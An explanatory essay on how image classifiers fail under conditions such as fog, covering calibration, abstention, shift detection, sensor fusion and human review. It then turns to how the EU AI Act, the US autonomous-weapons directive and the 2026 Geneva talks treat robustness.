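Consider a classifier that is 99% accurate in clear air and 80% accurate in fog, at a site with fog 5% of the time. These are the results for 10,000 images:

| Condition | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| Fog | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Total | 10,000 | 195 | 1.95% |

Overall accuracy is 98.05%, which sounds reassuring, yet about 51% of the errors occur in fog.

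If an opponent acts only in fog, the classifier's error rate is 20%, about ten times the average. The opponent can do this with a weather forecast and no knowledge of neural networks.

Using ten frames of a foggy truck instead of one may add little protection, because every frame shows the same truck through the same fog. A classifier that fails on one frame will probably fail on most of the others. With a 20% error rate per frame, the chance of getting all ten wrong would be about one in ten million if the errors were independent, but 20% if they coincided completely.

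Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent observations:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of frames and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With ten frames and a correlation of 0.9, the effective number is 10/9.1, or about 1.1. For the same reason, ten thousand test frames from four foggy mornings may provide little more information than four independent observations.

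### Operating limits and separate results

The simplest safeguard is to stop using the classifier in conditions it handles badly. Switching it off in fog would remove 100 of the 195 errors but leave 500 images to be handled some other way. If the gate stays open and unguarded while the classifier is off, an opponent who waits for fog gets through every time instead of one time in five.

An operating limit also needs a sensor that can detect when conditions have crossed it. The limit therefore has to be measurable, such as "at least 200 metres of visibility" rather than "no heavy fog", which is too vague for a machine to apply. Tesla's disputed degradation warnings show that the detection of poor conditions can itself fail.

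To set a limit, a buyer needs separate results for each condition. In a test set of 1,000 images that reflects the site's usual weather, only about 50 would show fog, and the 95% margin of error on the 80% figure would be about 11 percentage points. With 500 foggy images, it would be about 3.5 points, provided they came from many different days. Testers therefore have to collect far more images of rare conditions than such a test set would contain.

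Separate test results are useful only for the conditions tested. A classifier that passes one test in fog and another at dusk could still fail in fog at dusk.

### Confidence thresholds and abstention

A classifier can also abstain, which means passing an image to a person when its confidence is low. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on controlling the risk of image classification, cites a 1970 analysis of this trade-off by C. K. Chow. The rule follows from comparing two costs. If the confidence is accurate, acting on an answer has an expected cost of (1 − confidence) × the cost of an error. The system should therefore refer the image when

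confidence < 1 − (cost of a referral ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs $100 and a referral $2, the threshold is 98%.

The rule depends on good calibration, which tends to get worse in unfamiliar conditions. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration deteriorates under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up. Suppose the classifier in the fog example is at least 98% confident about 300 of the 500 foggy images, and 45 of those answers are wrong. The threshold catches 55 of the 100 errors, but 15% of the accepted answers are wrong, while the operator expected at most 2%.

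Engineers can recalibrate a model with temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by the same number before the softmax. This makes the confidences less extreme but largely preserves their order, so the system still refers much the same images first. If the classifier were 95% confident about every foggy image and right about 80% of them, scaling could correct the confidence to 80%, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration on ordinary test images without making abstention work better. Combining several networks did improve the order of the confidences.

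The same paper compared classifiers' abstention with that of an ideal system, which refers all its errors before any correct answers. An ideal system with 80% accuracy could refer 20% of images and get the rest right. Real classifiers fell further short of this ideal as digital corruptions became stronger, and the same trend appeared in cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital system.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar problem in large models that analyse satellite images. On clean images, confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Under cloud, blur and other shifts, the models made confident errors that no confidence threshold could catch without also rejecting many correct answers. These errors were a modest share of all predictions, but they are the ones on which an operator most needs the model to abstain.

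*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* also cites work by Wiles and colleagues, who found that larger models and training sets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data. The satellite results show that an operator can't assume this improvement.

Thick fog also removes information from the picture, so a classifier's confidence should fall whether or not its answer is right. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested whether confidence falls when information is removed by giving Google's Gemini only a third of the usual video frames. Gemini's confidence changed only modestly. That was reasonable if the remaining frames still showed the answer, so the result is a warning but not clear evidence of a fault.

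An organisation can also use abstention to hide misconduct, for example by making a credit model uncertain about loans above $20,000 (*Confidential Guardian*, 2025). An auditor can look for this by checking calibration, but a pass mark chosen on one dataset may fail when the data shifts. *Confidential Guardian* therefore suggests checking several datasets, from different periods and groups of people.

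### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier's confidence can stay high in fog, so some systems check directly for unfamiliar images. One common method stores the network's internal features for many training images. The system then measures the distance from a new image's features to the nearest stored ones and flags the image if the distance is too large.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs* describes earlier work that combined this kind of distance with the model's scores and made abstention more reliable on shifted data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* likewise recommends adding shift detection or a more robust ranking. *Beyond Accuracy* provides indirect evidence by comparing models' features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the model Clay stayed above 0.8 under the strongest cloud and blur, while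 DOFA fell to 0.44. A monitor might therefore detect clouds more easily with DOFA. But this comparison used a clean copy of each image, which an operator in real fog doesn't have.

Even a good detector sends many images to human review needlessly. Suppose one flags 90% of foggy images and 5% of clear ones. In a set of 10,000 images, 500 of them foggy, it flags 450 foggy images and 475 clear ones, so people have to review 925 images, more than half of them needlessly. If the classifier fails at its usual rates on the unflagged images, about 100 errors get through, compared with 195 without the detector.

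The detector also flags unfamiliar images, which aren't always the ones the classifier gets wrong. A web-scale model may correctly name a truck in a strange setting but misclassify an ordinary-looking truck half hidden by a wall, without the detector flagging the error. An opponent who knows about the detector has a reason to look for the second kind of view.

### Adding other sensors

Radar uses much longer wavelengths than visible light, so fog weakens its signal far less. A thermal camera can help in darkness. But adding a sensor means deciding what to do when the sensors give conflicting readings.

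Suppose a camera misclassifies 20% of trucks in fog and a radar system misclassifies 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 2% of the time and exactly one is wrong 26% of the time. When the two disagree, the operator can refer the case to a person, which is safer, or trust the radar alone, which keeps traffic moving. Trusting whichever system is more confident would again require well-calibrated confidence scores.

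Sensors are also less likely to fail independently when an opponent is involved. Fog affects a camera much more than a radar, but someone building a decoy truck can add metal panels and a heater to fool several sensors at once.

### People who check the answers

Human review is most useful when people and the classifier fail on different images, as they often did in the LAION-C tests. Its usefulness also depends on which images the reviewers check. Someone who checks all 10,000 answers in the fog example will find an error in about one of every 51, and may get used to agreeing with the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. If the system refers only the foggy images, one answer in five is wrong, which gives the reviewer more reason to stay alert.

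Fog hides trucks from human reviewers too, especially if they see only the camera's picture. Reviewers may also have only seconds to decide, and people who rarely do a task themselves can lose the skill to check it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports a proposal that would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects soldiers' essential skills.

The reviewer's role matters as much as their skill. A moment of inattention causes a delay if a person has to approve every action, but lets an error through if the person only monitors a system that acts by itself. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that, under revised US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, humans are expected to move from initiating to monitoring. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in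 critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### The EU AI Act and driving standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their use, but sets no minimum percentage. Providers must state accuracy in the instructions for use and, under Article 13, describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Stating only that the classifier in the example is 98.05% accurate would leave out the most important of these circumstances.

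These duties don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to two fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026 (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

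Systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes critics who expect companies to rush products to market before the deadline. The rule could also discourage companies from redesigning old products to make them more robust, since a significant change would trigger the duties. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by contrast, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only delayed them.

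The Act exempts systems made only for military purposes, and cars come mostly under separate EU vehicle rules. Carmakers also use international standards that divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronic systems, and ISO/SAE 21434 with cyberattacks. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when fog blocks the view of a working camera. Developers who follow it look for unknown hazardous situations as well as reducing the known ones.

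Engineers who work on automated driving call the conditions a system can handle its operational design domain, which may include roads, speeds, weather and time of day. The relevant standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and none sets a minimum accuracy for classifiers in fog.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) addresses both kinds of hostile environment. It requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test with random nuisances would not meet that standard, because random nuisances do not adapt to the system being tested. The standard does not require worst-case robustness either, since testers may leave out attacks that no real opponent could carry out.

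A weapon must also keep to limits of time, place and other relevant conditions that match its operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the geographic and environmental limits were new in 2023 and that the wording on test results had become softer. The Department of Defense's 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence".

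Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A weapon approved for a clear desert needs a new review before use in a foggy harbour if the earlier approval doesn't cover the change. It also needs one if the expected countermeasures change substantially.

The directive allows officials to request a waiver in cases of urgent military need. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles need no senior review. Weapons whose software only suggests targets for an operator to select also need none, but the testing rules still apply to them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stresses that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop".

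The 2023 directive lists decoys, enemy countermeasures and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes of failure. It sets no maximum failure rate and states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never attacking.

This wording may no longer be current, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026. It also ordered yearly reviews, which give the directive its first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is more demanding than performing well within stated limits, but the memorandum doesn't specify how much performance a system must maintain.

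In a letter to the defense secretary objecting to the short deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an opponent could make a hastily fielded weapon hit friendly troops or civilians to get the host country to restrict US bases. Such an opponent would want the classifier to report a target where there is none. A test that counts only missed targets would not measure these false alarms.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the US Government Accountability Office asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may only mean that they had looked for them. More worryingly, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The projects included tools as well as weapons,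 and some were at an early stage, so these answers don't necessarily show breaches of the directive.

Without monitoring, nobody would know how often a classifier fails in fog on the battlefield. According to Liang, a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would create a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. But the testing office it relies on faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

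### The Geneva decision

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, already apply to them.

On 21 November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they left open whether it would be binding. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

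Before this compromise, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Reuters, as cited in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The previous review conference, in 2021, had also failed to start treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel, and reported that a US proposal for a voluntary code of conduct had won little support.

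The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Robustness tests can help assess whether a weapon is unpredictable, but they can't determine how a treaty should define the word. Testers might establish that a classifier fails on 20% of foggy images without being able to predict which trucks it will get wrong. A treaty could require a known failure rate or, much harder to satisfy, require the operator to know what the weapon will hit.

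### Banning such uses or comparing them with people

Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Their case rests partly on the kinds of failure that robustness tests reveal, but some of their objections would remain even if classifiers were perfect. Recognising a person with a rifle doesn't settle whether that person is a lawful target or whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. It may also be unclear who is accountable for a machine's decision.

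The opposing argument is that people also make mistakes, especially when they are tired, frightened or unable to see well. The White House memorandum asserts that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. If a classifier is 80% accurate in fog and the guard who would do the job instead is 75% accurate, refusing to use the classifier causes more errors. Delay can be dangerous too. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order for US commanders to weigh the risk of waiting for anti-drone systems against the risk of using them.

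This comparison is fair only if the person and the machine face the same conditions. The reported figures for Project Maven, for example, include no human score for snow. A person working alone is also not always the right alternative, since a person advised by a classifier might do better or worse than either alone. The argument for machines is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where people may be too slow to respond. The Red Cross's proposal would restrict such systems without necessarily banning them, so the two sides disagree less about them than about weapons that target people.

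A classifier can also be easier to exploit than human guards with the same error rate, because copies of it tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a hundred gates each have a different guard, and a certain trick fools one guard in five. An opponent who gets past one guard may still be caught by the next. If all the gates use the same camera and software, a trick that works at one will probably work at the others in similar conditions, so the opponent needs to discover it only once.
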